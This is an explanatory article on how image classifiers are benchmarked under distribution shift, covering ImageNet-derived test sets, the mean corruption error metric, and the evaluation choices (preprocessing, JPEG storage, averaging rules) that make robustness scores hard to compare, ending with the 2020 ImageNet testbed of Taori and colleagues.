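# Leaderboards and testbeds for measuring how image classifiers handle distribution shift

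## Distribution shift and the ImageNet test sets

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Its accuracy usually falls when new pictures differ from those examples, and from 2018 researchers released a series of test sets to measure the drop. Leaderboards and testbeds followed. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on an agreed test. A testbed provides shared code for running many models on many test sets in the same way, and stores the results. Most of these tools reuse a small group of test sets, nearly all based on ImageNet.

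ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The version that most researchers use has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, and a validation set of 50,000 images used for testing. An ImageNet classifier computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which that answer matches the label, and top-1 error is the remainder. Top-5 accuracy only requires the right label to be among the five classes with the highest scores. AlexNet, a 2012 network that serves as a historical reference point, reaches a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, reaches about 76%.

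Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set estimates accuracy only on further images from the same distribution, meaning the process that produced the images and their labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, calculate that 10,000 test images are enough to estimate this accuracy to within about one percentage point. The calculation doesn't cover images from a different process. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings, and its objects often appear on typical backgrounds and from familiar angles. Cows, for example, tend to stand on green pasture, so a classifier can label many cows correctly by recognising grass. This shortcut also works on the validation set, because the cows there tend to stand on pasture too.

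Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Standard accuracy is the model's accuracy on the original test set, and shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the test set with the shift.

### Synthetic and natural shift

Researchers produce a distribution shift either by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or blur (a synthetic shift), or by comparing sets of unmodified images collected in different ways (a natural shift).

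With a synthetic shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed. If an algorithm adds fog to a photograph, for example, any error that a classifier makes only on the foggy version comes from the fog, and the experimenter can increase the fog gradually. But the artificial fog may not resemble anything in real photographs. Natural shifts avoid this problem, but nobody can list everything that differs between two collections of photographs. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which properties of their new images caused the loss of accuracy.

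In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested how far results on one kind of shift carry over to the other in the case of blur. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and found that performance on algorithmic blur tracked performance on natural blur. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one family of distortions and a small set of images.

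The test sets that later tools reuse most are these:

| Test set | Images | Classes | Shift | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 under each of 75 alterations | 1,000 | synthetic | ImageNet validation set |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 under each of 75 alterations | 10 | synthetic | CIFAR-10 test set |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 in each of three variants | 1,000 | natural | Flickr |
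| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 shared with ImageNet | natural | photographs by crowd workers at home |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | natural | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | natural | Google image search |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | natural | mainly Flickr |

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 distortion algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. The algorithms cover noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each runs at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Where they could, they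 also varied the distortion from image to image, so that no two photographs have the same fog pattern. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, which later complicated comparisons between scores.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, an older dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. It takes much less compute to run. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the same project, that results on 32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, so a good CIFAR-10-C score is weak evidence about performance on ImageNet-C.

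Seventy-five error rates per model are too many to compare at a glance, and a plain average would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. Fog often hides an object; a change in brightness seldom does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on it. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

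$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

Papers usually report mean corruption error as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with a corruption error of 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted glass. Scores can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network with roughly AlexNet's accuracy, scores 104.4, largely because its corruption error on JPEG compression is 134.

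The choice of AlexNet as the baseline is a convention. According to the paper, any baseline would do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make mCE an ordinary average of error rates. But the choice does affect how corruptions are weighted, because an extra point of error raises mCE more on a corruption that AlexNet handles fairly well than on one it handles poorly.

A low mCE can also have a dull explanation. A classifier that makes fewer errors on clean images will tend to make fewer on corrupted ones as well, even if corruption costs it just as much accuracy. Relative mCE tries to isolate that cost by subtracting each model's clean error first:

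$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. Suppose some corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 83.5%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 65.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 65.9/83.5, or 79%, a clear improvement. But its error rose by 42 points and AlexNet's by 40, so its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. This example is hypothetical, but ResNet-50's actual relative mCE over all 15 corruptions is also 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that, apart from the general rise in accuracy, robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

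A classifier can still do better on both measures despite having lower standard accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). Relative mCE can be misleading on its own, because a classifier that is poor on clean images has little accuracy to lose and can therefore look robust.

ImageNet-C depends on networks not being trained on its corruptions, because it is meant to measure how a classifier copes with corruptions it has not met before, as people cope with a new photo filter. Earlier work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to other types. A network trained on the test corruptions could therefore get a low mCE without any wider robustness. The 2018 version prohibits training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version also says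 that networks should not be trained on them, but it calls the practice discouraged and asks researchers to disclose it if they do it.

Other distortions are allowed in training, including uniform noise and standard cropping and mirroring. The benchmark also provides four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Speckle noise is a grey area because it is not on the test list but closely resembles the three noises that are. Training on it partly prepares a model for the noise part of the test.

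### The newly collected test sets

ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet distribution, so Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew candidate images from Flickr, restricted to uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the images in grids of 48 and were asked to select those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation images for comparison.

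Every model they tested lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points. To sort out the possible causes, the authors split the change in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the distributions behind them and $L$ is the error:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

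The last bracket is sampling error, which is far too small with 10,000 images to explain the drop. The first measures how much years of tuning against the same validation images had inflated the models' scores. If that were the main cause, accuracy should have dropped most for the newest and most heavily tuned models, but it dropped least for them. New accuracy followed a straight line, roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The authors acknowledge that this test would miss a penalty that affected all models equally. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions that arose despite the effort to avoid one.

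The three variants of ImageNetV2 show how little it takes. All use correctly labelled images from the same pool of candidates and differ only in selection frequency:

| Variant | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The headline result comes from MatchedFrequency, the variant that imitates the original frequencies. The size of the drop is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found statistical biases in the construction of ImageNetV2 and estimated that correcting for them shrinks the drop to 3.6%.

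Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately made their test set differ from ImageNet. They paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. An ImageNet classifier can be tested on only 113 of the 313 classes, which contain 18,574 of the 50,000 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). On these shared classes, six networks, ranging from AlexNet to the best of 2018, performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet.

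ObjectNet has no training set, and its conditions of use are unusually strict. The licence forbids updating any model's parameters on its images. Each image also has a one-pixel red border, which helps people find stray copies in training data. Users must remove the border before testing.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that Barbu and colleagues should have run recognition models on individual objects rather than whole cluttered scenes. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the difficulty of locating the object. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as largely centred and unobstructed, which would make this less of a problem, and the reanalysis acknowledges that some ImageNet photographs also contain several objects.

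ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 failed to classify. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with two versions of the network and ten crops of each image. They discarded an image if any crop was classified correctly or if confidence in the correct class exceeded 15%. They then kept at most 15 images for each type of confusion (Persian cat for lynx, for example) and picked clear, single-object pictures by hand. Of the 81,413 images downloaded for dragonflies, 8,925 remained after the network's filter, 1,452 after the cap and 80 in the final dataset.

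ImageNet-A uses 200 ImageNet classes chosen so that confusing them would be a gross error, which rules out distinctions such as Norwich terriers versus Norfolk terriers. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced the dataset, puts human accuracy at about 90%. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet images of the same classes, but DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, gets about 2% on ImageNet-A. Many networks evidently share the same weaknesses. The filter forces ResNet-50's score close to zero, so the first few points by which another model beats it may reflect the selection more than any robustness.

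Two further sets replace photographs with other kinds of pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) made ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, to test a training method that discourages reliance on texture. They searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the results to black-and-white images, took 100 per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 left, they filled the gap with flipped and rotated copies, so this natural test set includes a few altered duplicates. The paper reports 50,000 images in total, while the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 50,889 in the released files. AlexNet classifies 12% of the images correctly.

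*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions). Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students checked them again. The choice of 200 classes depended partly on how many renditions were available, since people draw strawberries more often than radiators. The set also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, without the mirrored duplicates, so a model's scores on the two sets are not fully independent.

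The paper reports errors on ImageNet-R beside errors on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 7.9% on the ordinary images, a gap of 56 percentage points. Using its error of about 24% on all 1,000 classes as the baseline would understate the gap as about 40 points.

### What the releases left to their users

Each release supplied labelled images and a metric for scoring classifiers on them. ImageNet-C used mean corruption error (mCE), with AlexNet as the baseline. The natural test sets used top-1 accuracy or error, sometimes with top-5 as well.

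Users had to decide the rest, starting with preprocessing. Images must be resized and cropped to fit a network's input size, and using one crop can give a different answer from using ten. ImageNet-C came in a standard size and a larger one for the Inception family of networks. On the 200-class sets, users had to decide whether a model with 1,000 possible answers could choose among all of them or only the 200 that occur in the test. Restricting the choice to 200 can raise the model's score but not lower it, because it removes only wrong answers. ObjectNet users also had to match its class names to ImageNet's.

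The releases also used different baselines and sets of models. Wang and colleagues measured improvement from AlexNet, while most of the ImageNet-R experiments started from ResNet-50. The main table for ImageNet-C has seven networks, and the ObjectNet comparison has six. Recht and colleagues ranked at least 65 models on ImageNetV2, which was enough to reveal a straight line. Anyone who wanted to look for such a line on the other test sets had to gather the models and run them.

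## Why early robustness scores could not be compared (2018–2020)

A robustness score depends on the evaluation script as well as the model. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) downloaded published models and reran them on the shifted test sets. Most of their scores matched the published ones, but their scores for CLIP ViT-L-14, a large network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, differed from OpenAI's by as much as 6% on some tasks.

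Before the first large testbeds appeared in 2020, each research group made its own choices about preprocessing, test files, permitted answers and averaging. Any of these choices can alter the same model's score, and some can change which of two models ranks higher.

### From image file to network input

ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, but a typical network takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to decode each file, resize the picture and crop it. Resizing needs an interpolation rule, which computes each new pixel from the old ones near it. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, bilinear interpolation blends the four closest, and cubic interpolation uses a larger neighbourhood.

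Software libraries decode and resize images in slightly different ways, and *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) turned these differences into a test set called ImageNet-S. It covers three common decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizing methods (three interpolation rules, each as implemented in Pillow and in OpenCV). The decoder comparison always uses Pillow's bilinear resizing, so only the decoder varies. The files store raw pixel values because saving the images as JPEGs again would have altered them. Because of these library differences, a paper that reports only resizing its images to 256 pixels and cropping the central 224 does not fully specify the network's input. Feuer and colleagues use the name "ImageNet-S" for a different test set, ImageNet-Sketch.

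Scores also depended on how images were cropped. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ResNet-50 on ten crops per image (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each) and averaged the class probabilities. This improved the mean corruption error (mCE), but by no more than the gain in standard accuracy would explain. A ten-crop score listed among single-crop scores would still look like an advance in robustness.

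Heavier preprocessing can also change the score. Running a standard denoising algorithm on every image before passing it to ResNet-50 raised mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1, apparently because the algorithm blurred fine detail even in images that had no noise. Nobody would add such a step by accident, but the 5.4-point change is larger than the gap between ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with batch normalization, an older network that scores 81.6.

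Input resolution also matters. ImageNet-C has standard, Inception-sized, and 64-by-64-pixel editions, and there is a separate version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced dataset. A score on one edition can't substitute for a score on another, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had already warned about 32-pixel images.

### Test-set versions and permitted answers

Average accuracy on ImageNetV2 differs by almost 14 points depending on which of its three variants is used. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) list six versions, because each variant also has a copy re-encoded with JPEG settings similar to those of the original ImageNet files. They use the re-encoded copy of MatchedFrequency by default. ObjectNet also had more than one version. Taori and colleagues tested on a beta release obtained directly from its creators and,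 as the creators had instructed, cropped two pixels from each side of every image.

Evaluators also had to decide which answers to count. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues considered only the model's scores for classes that occur in the test set. This raises the accuracy of random guessing on ImageNet-A from 0.1%, with 1,000 possible answers, to 0.5%, with 200. Feuer and colleagues report ImageNet-A accuracies of only 1.8% for AlexNet and 1.9% for ResNet-34, so random guessing among 200 classes achieves more than a quarter of either network's accuracy. The restriction's effect on a stronger network depends on how often its wrong answers fall outside the 200 classes, which can't be estimated from the guessing level.

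Using top-5 instead of top-1 accuracy makes a much larger difference. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ResNet-50 averages 39.2% top-1 and 59.3% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-C.

### JPEG compression in the ImageNet-C files

Researchers can test a model on ImageNet-C by downloading the corrupted images (on-disk corruptions) or by running the corruption code on the original validation images during the test (in-memory corruptions). The two methods should give the same result, except that the downloadable images are JPEGs. JPEG compression discards some detail, so a downloaded picture with added Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich disclosed this when they released the files.

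Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that compression of the saved test images could largely determine a network's score. They trained one Inception v3 network on ordinary ImageNet images and another on images with Gaussian noise added at varying strengths. They then tested both networks on the downloaded, compressed files and on corruptions computed in memory with Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the in-memory images correctly, but only 10% of the saved ones. In one pair of pictures that people can hardly tell apart, it recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the uncompressed version and classified the compressed version as a submarine.

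The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, on disk | Noise-trained, on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
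| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |

Noise training raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points when the test images are kept in memory, but appears to raise it by only 3.7 when they are saved to disk as JPEGs. Compression slightly lowers the ordinary network's accuracy on this corruption, but it removes nearly all of the noise-trained network's gain. This is probably because that network was trained on noise that changes every pixel independently, whereas JPEG encodes the picture in small blocks and rounds off their finest detail, which gives the noise a different texture.

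For fog and contrast, the file format can change which network scores higher. At the three mildest severities of both corruptions, the ordinary network leads in memory but trails on disk. At the mildest contrast setting, for example, it leads by 68.2% to 66.5% in memory and trails by 62.5% to 63.9% on disk. At the two highest severities it wins either way, but by less on disk, where its lead on the thickest fog shrinks from 11.4 points to 2.5. Testing in memory therefore makes noise training look much more harmful in fog than testing on the downloaded files does.

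Ford and colleagues also report averages over the whole benchmark, but these are harder to compare than the results for single corruptions because the in-memory averages cover fewer corruptions than the on-disk ones. Installation problems kept them from running motion blur, snow and frost in memory. The ordinary network averaged 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on disk, and the noise-trained one averaged 52.6% and 42.7%.

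CIFAR-10-C avoids the complication because its files store exact pixel values. Ford and colleagues found that training with mild Gaussian noise raised a network's accuracy on its shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%. That 32.5-point gain is much closer to the in-memory gain on ImageNet (28.8 points) than to the on-disk one (4.5 points). The datasets and networks also differ, but someone comparing the downloadable versions of the two benchmarks could easily blame image size for a difference that comes partly from the file format.

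The in-memory result is not clearly the better measure of robustness. The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on the test corruptions, which include Gaussian noise, and in memory the noise-trained network is tested on almost exactly the noise it was trained on. Compression changes the noise in the saved files, so they could be seen as the stricter test of whether a network has learned anything general about noise. But a "Gaussian noise" score from the saved files measures the effects of noise and compression together, so a reader needs to know which version produced the score. Ford and colleagues asked later researchers to keep the two versions apart, and Taori and colleagues recorded them as separate test conditions in their testbed.

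Feuer and colleagues ran both versions two years later and sometimes found significant discrepancies. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | In memory | On disk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 83.9 | 76.1 | 7.9 |
| ViT-L-16-384 | 75.3 | 65.7 | 9.5 |
| FixResNeXt101-V2 | 72.6 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-152 (SimCLR) | 63.8 | 57.4 | 6.4 |
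| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 42.4 | 39.6 | 2.8 |
| AlexNet | 23.1 | 20.2 | 2.9 |

All fourteen models tested scored lower on disk than in memory, but the drop ranged from almost nothing to 13 points, so no fixed adjustment would convert one kind of score into the other. FixResNeXt101-V2, a large network trained on about a billion images, leads CLIP ViT-L-14 by 11.7 points in memory but by only 1.5 on disk. The ResNet-152, which learned most of its features from unlabelled images by a method called SimCLR, beats CLIP in memory but trails it by 0.7 points on disk. Each score has a stated margin of error of up to half a point, so it is safer to conclude only that the ResNet-152's lead disappeared.

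JPEG compression may not account for the whole difference. Ford and colleagues used the original corruption code, but the testbed that Feuer and colleagues relied on uses versions rewritten to run fast on graphics processors. The testbed also offers frosted-glass blur, a hard corruption, only on disk. Removing it from the average would raise ResNet-50's accuracy by about one point, according to a calculation from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. A change of that size matters for the models with small differences but is far too small to explain a 13-point difference.

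Feuer and colleagues saved computing time by testing on a tenth of ImageNet-C, and found the subset a very good approximation of the full set. This is plausible because a tenth of the validation set is still 5,000 images. At that size, an accuracy near 50% on one corruption at one severity has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and averaging over many corruptions reduces it. Using a subset therefore matters much less than the choice of file format, which remains unsettled. A 2026 study of attention transfer, in which one network reuses another's attention patterns, generated its own ImageNet-C as PNG files, which lose no detail.

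### How the averaging rule can pick the winner

Two researchers who agree on every individual error rate can still disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness. AlexNet's errors on them, averaged over the five severities, are 88.6% and 56.5%, according to the appendix of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper. Model A has an error of 60% on noise and 30% on brightness, while Model B has 66% and 25%.

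The plain averages favour model A:

$$\frac{60+30}{2} = 45.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{66+25}{2} = 45.5$$

The mCE formula divides each error by AlexNet's before averaging, and it favours model B:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{A} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{88.6}+\frac{30}{56.5}\right) = 60.4\%$$

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{B} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{66}{88.6}+\frac{25}{56.5}\right) = 59.4\%$$

The order changes because one point of error on brightness adds 1.77 points to the corruption error, while one point on noise adds 1.13. Model B is 6 points worse on noise and 5 points better on brightness, and with these weights its gain on brightness outweighs its loss on noise. Across the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error is lowest on brightness and highest on impulse noise (92.3%), so a mistake on a brightened image counts about 1.6 times as much as one on an image with impulse noise.

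Changing the reference network would also change the weights. Replacing AlexNet's errors in the formula with ResNet-50's, which are about 70.9% and 32.2% on the two corruptions, would give model A a score of 88.9 and model B a score of 85.4. B's lead would grow from 1.0 to 3.5 points. None of these weightings reflects how often noise or changes in brightness occur in practice. A user who knew those frequencies could choose weights with better justification than any of the formulas provides.

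Scores also depend on which corruptions are averaged, especially for methods that train on noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports results with and without the three noise corruptions. On all of ImageNet-C, noise training raises ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 51.1%, a gain of 11.9 points. Without the noise corruptions, accuracy rises from 42.3% to 47.7%, a gain of 5.4 points. Only the smaller gain is measured entirely on corruptions unlike those in training. Ford and colleagues left only Gaussian noise out of their overall averages. In their in-memory results, noise training adds 7.6 points under this rule and would have added 9.3 with Gaussian noise included.

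Some summaries also divide by standard accuracy. Feuer and colleagues define robustness as average accuracy on the shifted test sets divided by accuracy on ImageNet. For synthetic shifts, they average over Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm has changed the visual style of the images, and the in-memory and on-disk versions of ImageNet-C, which they count as separate datasets. FixResNeXt101-V2 is more accurate than CLIP ViT-L-14 on all three. Yet its robustness is lower, at 65.6% against 67.6%, because its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is 86.4% and CLIP's is 76.2%. It is reasonable to measure how much accuracy a model keeps, but anyone choosing a model for corrupted images would want the one that classifies more of them correctly.

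### Baselines shared between papers

Papers proposing new training methods in this period drew their baselines from the same few networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich report standard errors of 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 25.6% for DenseNet-121. The 2020 paper on noise training starts from the same two networks but reports the equivalent accuracies, 76.1% and 74.4%.

The two papers report ResNet-50's corruption robustness on different scales. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, and the later paper reports an average accuracy of 39.2%. To compare them, a reader has to multiply each of ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's error on that corruption and average the products. This gives an error of 61.0%, or an accuracy of 39.0%, which matches the later figure to within rounding. The papers evidently share a baseline, which the later one either copied or reproduced by running the same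 public network again. The close match also suggests that both used the saved JPEG files.

Ford and colleagues noted that Hendrycks and Dietterich had used the saved files of corrupted images, as had the paper that introduced Stylized ImageNet. That paper's training on stylized pictures lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, and the two scores are comparable because both were measured on the saved files. A researcher who computed the corruptions in memory could easily copy either number into a results table and so compare scores from different tests.

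The Inception v3 results show how large the error could become. Dividing each network's error on Gaussian noise by AlexNet's published 88.6% gives these corruption errors:

| Inception v3 | In memory | On disk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Noise training | 36.7 | 67.4 |

If a researcher copied the ordinary network's score of 71.6 from a paper that used the saved files, then tested the noise-trained network in memory, the improvement would appear to be 34.9 points. When both networks are tested on the saved files, it is 4.2 points.

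Even a researcher who reruns every network can introduce a smaller version of this error by using the published AlexNet errors as the denominator of mCE. Those errors were measured on the saved files, and Feuer and colleagues found that AlexNet does about 3 points better in memory. Dividing its in-memory errors by the published values would give AlexNet an mCE of roughly 96, when by definition it should score 100. Other networks' scores would fall by a similar amount, so a table that mixed the two procedures would favour the in-memory entries.

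Researchers sometimes have to copy published scores because some companies do not release their models. The main results table of Feuer and colleagues includes three models they could not test directly, SEER, BASIC and ALIGN, alongside models they ran themselves. They call a model robust if its standard accuracy is at least 75% and it keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Only three models meet this standard on natural shifts, and the figures for two of them, BASIC and ALIGN, come from their developers. Both are well above the 90% threshold, at 97.3% and 98.2%, so a moderate difference in evaluation would not change whether they count as robust, but it could reverse their order.

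When models are public, a researcher can run the baseline and the new model through the same script instead of copying scores from other papers. This takes little work for one baseline, but comparing dozens of training methods on several test sets means obtaining every model, matching the preprocessing each one requires, and repeating the evaluation whenever a new test set appears.

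## The 204-model ImageNet testbed (2020)

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 trained ImageNet classifiers under 213 settings and published the code and results as a testbed. Each setting is one test set prepared and scored in a particular way. The testbed stores about a billion predictions, which the authors describe as 100 times more than earlier studies had collected. A few of the 43,452 combinations of model and setting have no results because the authors lacked the computing resources. For example, the paper's results table has no corruption average for EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student), the most accurate model in the collection.

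An early manuscript of the testbed paper, from late 2019, had results on ImageNetV2 and one set of video frames. The July 2020 version by Taori and colleagues covered 196 models in 211 conditions, and the final version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and reached similar conclusions.

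### Models and evaluation settings

The models fall into three groups. Standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, were trained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet images without any special attempt to make them robust. Robust models use a training method or design change intended to make them more robust, called a robustness intervention. The remaining models were trained on much more data, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs.

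The paper's main text lists 78 standard models, 86 robust models and 30 trained on more data, which add up to only 194. The appendix labels every model individually and has 88 standard models and the same numbers in the other two groups, for a total of 204. The paper also gives 78 as the number of standard models in its opening plot, so it is unclear whether the authors left ten out of their analysis or miscounted. The difference matters a little because the standard models define the baseline for judging all the others.

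The line between standard and robust models is partly a matter of judgement. EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training images according to an automatically chosen policy, count as standard, while ResNet-50s trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, count as robust. The robust group also includes 14 ResNet-50s that the authors trained on corrupted images, 13 of them on a single corruption and one on a mixture of four. These 14 networks share a design and a training schedule, so they provide a cleaner comparison than models from different laboratories.

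Corruptions account for most of the 213 settings because each severity counts separately. The paper lists 38 corruptions, but they come from only 20 distortions. Eighteen of these appear twice, once computed in memory and once read from disk, because of the JPEG problem Ford and colleagues found. The other synthetic settings are Stylized ImageNet and four adversarial attacks, which calculate tiny pixel changes that will make a particular network fail. Among the attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the strongest allows a change of at most 2 on a scale of 255. Attacks take a lot of computing time, so most models were attacked on only a tenth of the images.

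The natural settings include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each video example has a central frame, called the anchor, and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people. The testbed scores these videos in two ways. Anchor accuracy counts only the anchors, and comparing it with ImageNet accuracy shows the effect of moving from photographs to video. Worst-frame accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model classifies every frame correctly. Comparing it with anchor accuracy shows how sensitive the model is to small changes between frames.

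Some of these test sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so the authors use class-matched evaluation, which measures standard and shifted accuracy over the same classes. The two video sets use 30 and 24 broader categories. Without matching, a difference in accuracy caused by easier or harder classes could be mistaken for an effect of the shift. The authors also redrew their plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes to check that the matching had not skewed their results.

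### How the code standardizes a test

To add a model, a researcher writes a short Python file. In the example given by Taori and colleagues, the file for ResNet-50 contains:

- a transform, which resizes each image to 256 pixels and crops it to 224
- a normalization, which rescales the colour values to the range that the network expects
- a loader, which fetches the trained network
- a name and a batch size, the number of images to process at once

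The transform must produce pixel values between 0 and 1. The testbed then applies any corruption before normalizing the image and passing it to the network, so noise has the same strength for every model, even if two networks take differently scaled colour values. The inputs still differ because each model keeps its own resizing and cropping.

Some models can't classify an image in a single pass. Randomized smoothing, for example, is a defence against adversarial attacks in which the network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the prediction. A researcher can supply a custom classification function for such a model, and the rest of the evaluation stays the same.

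To add an evaluation setting, a researcher writes a similar file that gives a name, a dataset and the number of images. The researcher can also specify a perturbation, a metric and a list of permitted classes. Without a custom metric, the testbed reports top-1 and top-5 accuracy. The perturbation function can receive the model as well as the images. Adversarial attacks need the model because they tailor their changes to it.

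The evaluation setting defines which classes a model can predict, so all models choose among the same classes on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. It also defines whether corruption scores are based on images saved to files or computed in memory.

A single command then runs any list of models on any list of settings. The researcher can check the new results before adding them to a shared database, which also stores the models' scores for individual classes. Anyone who later wants a different metric can often calculate it from these stored predictions without obtaining or rerunning the model.

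### Effective and relative robustness

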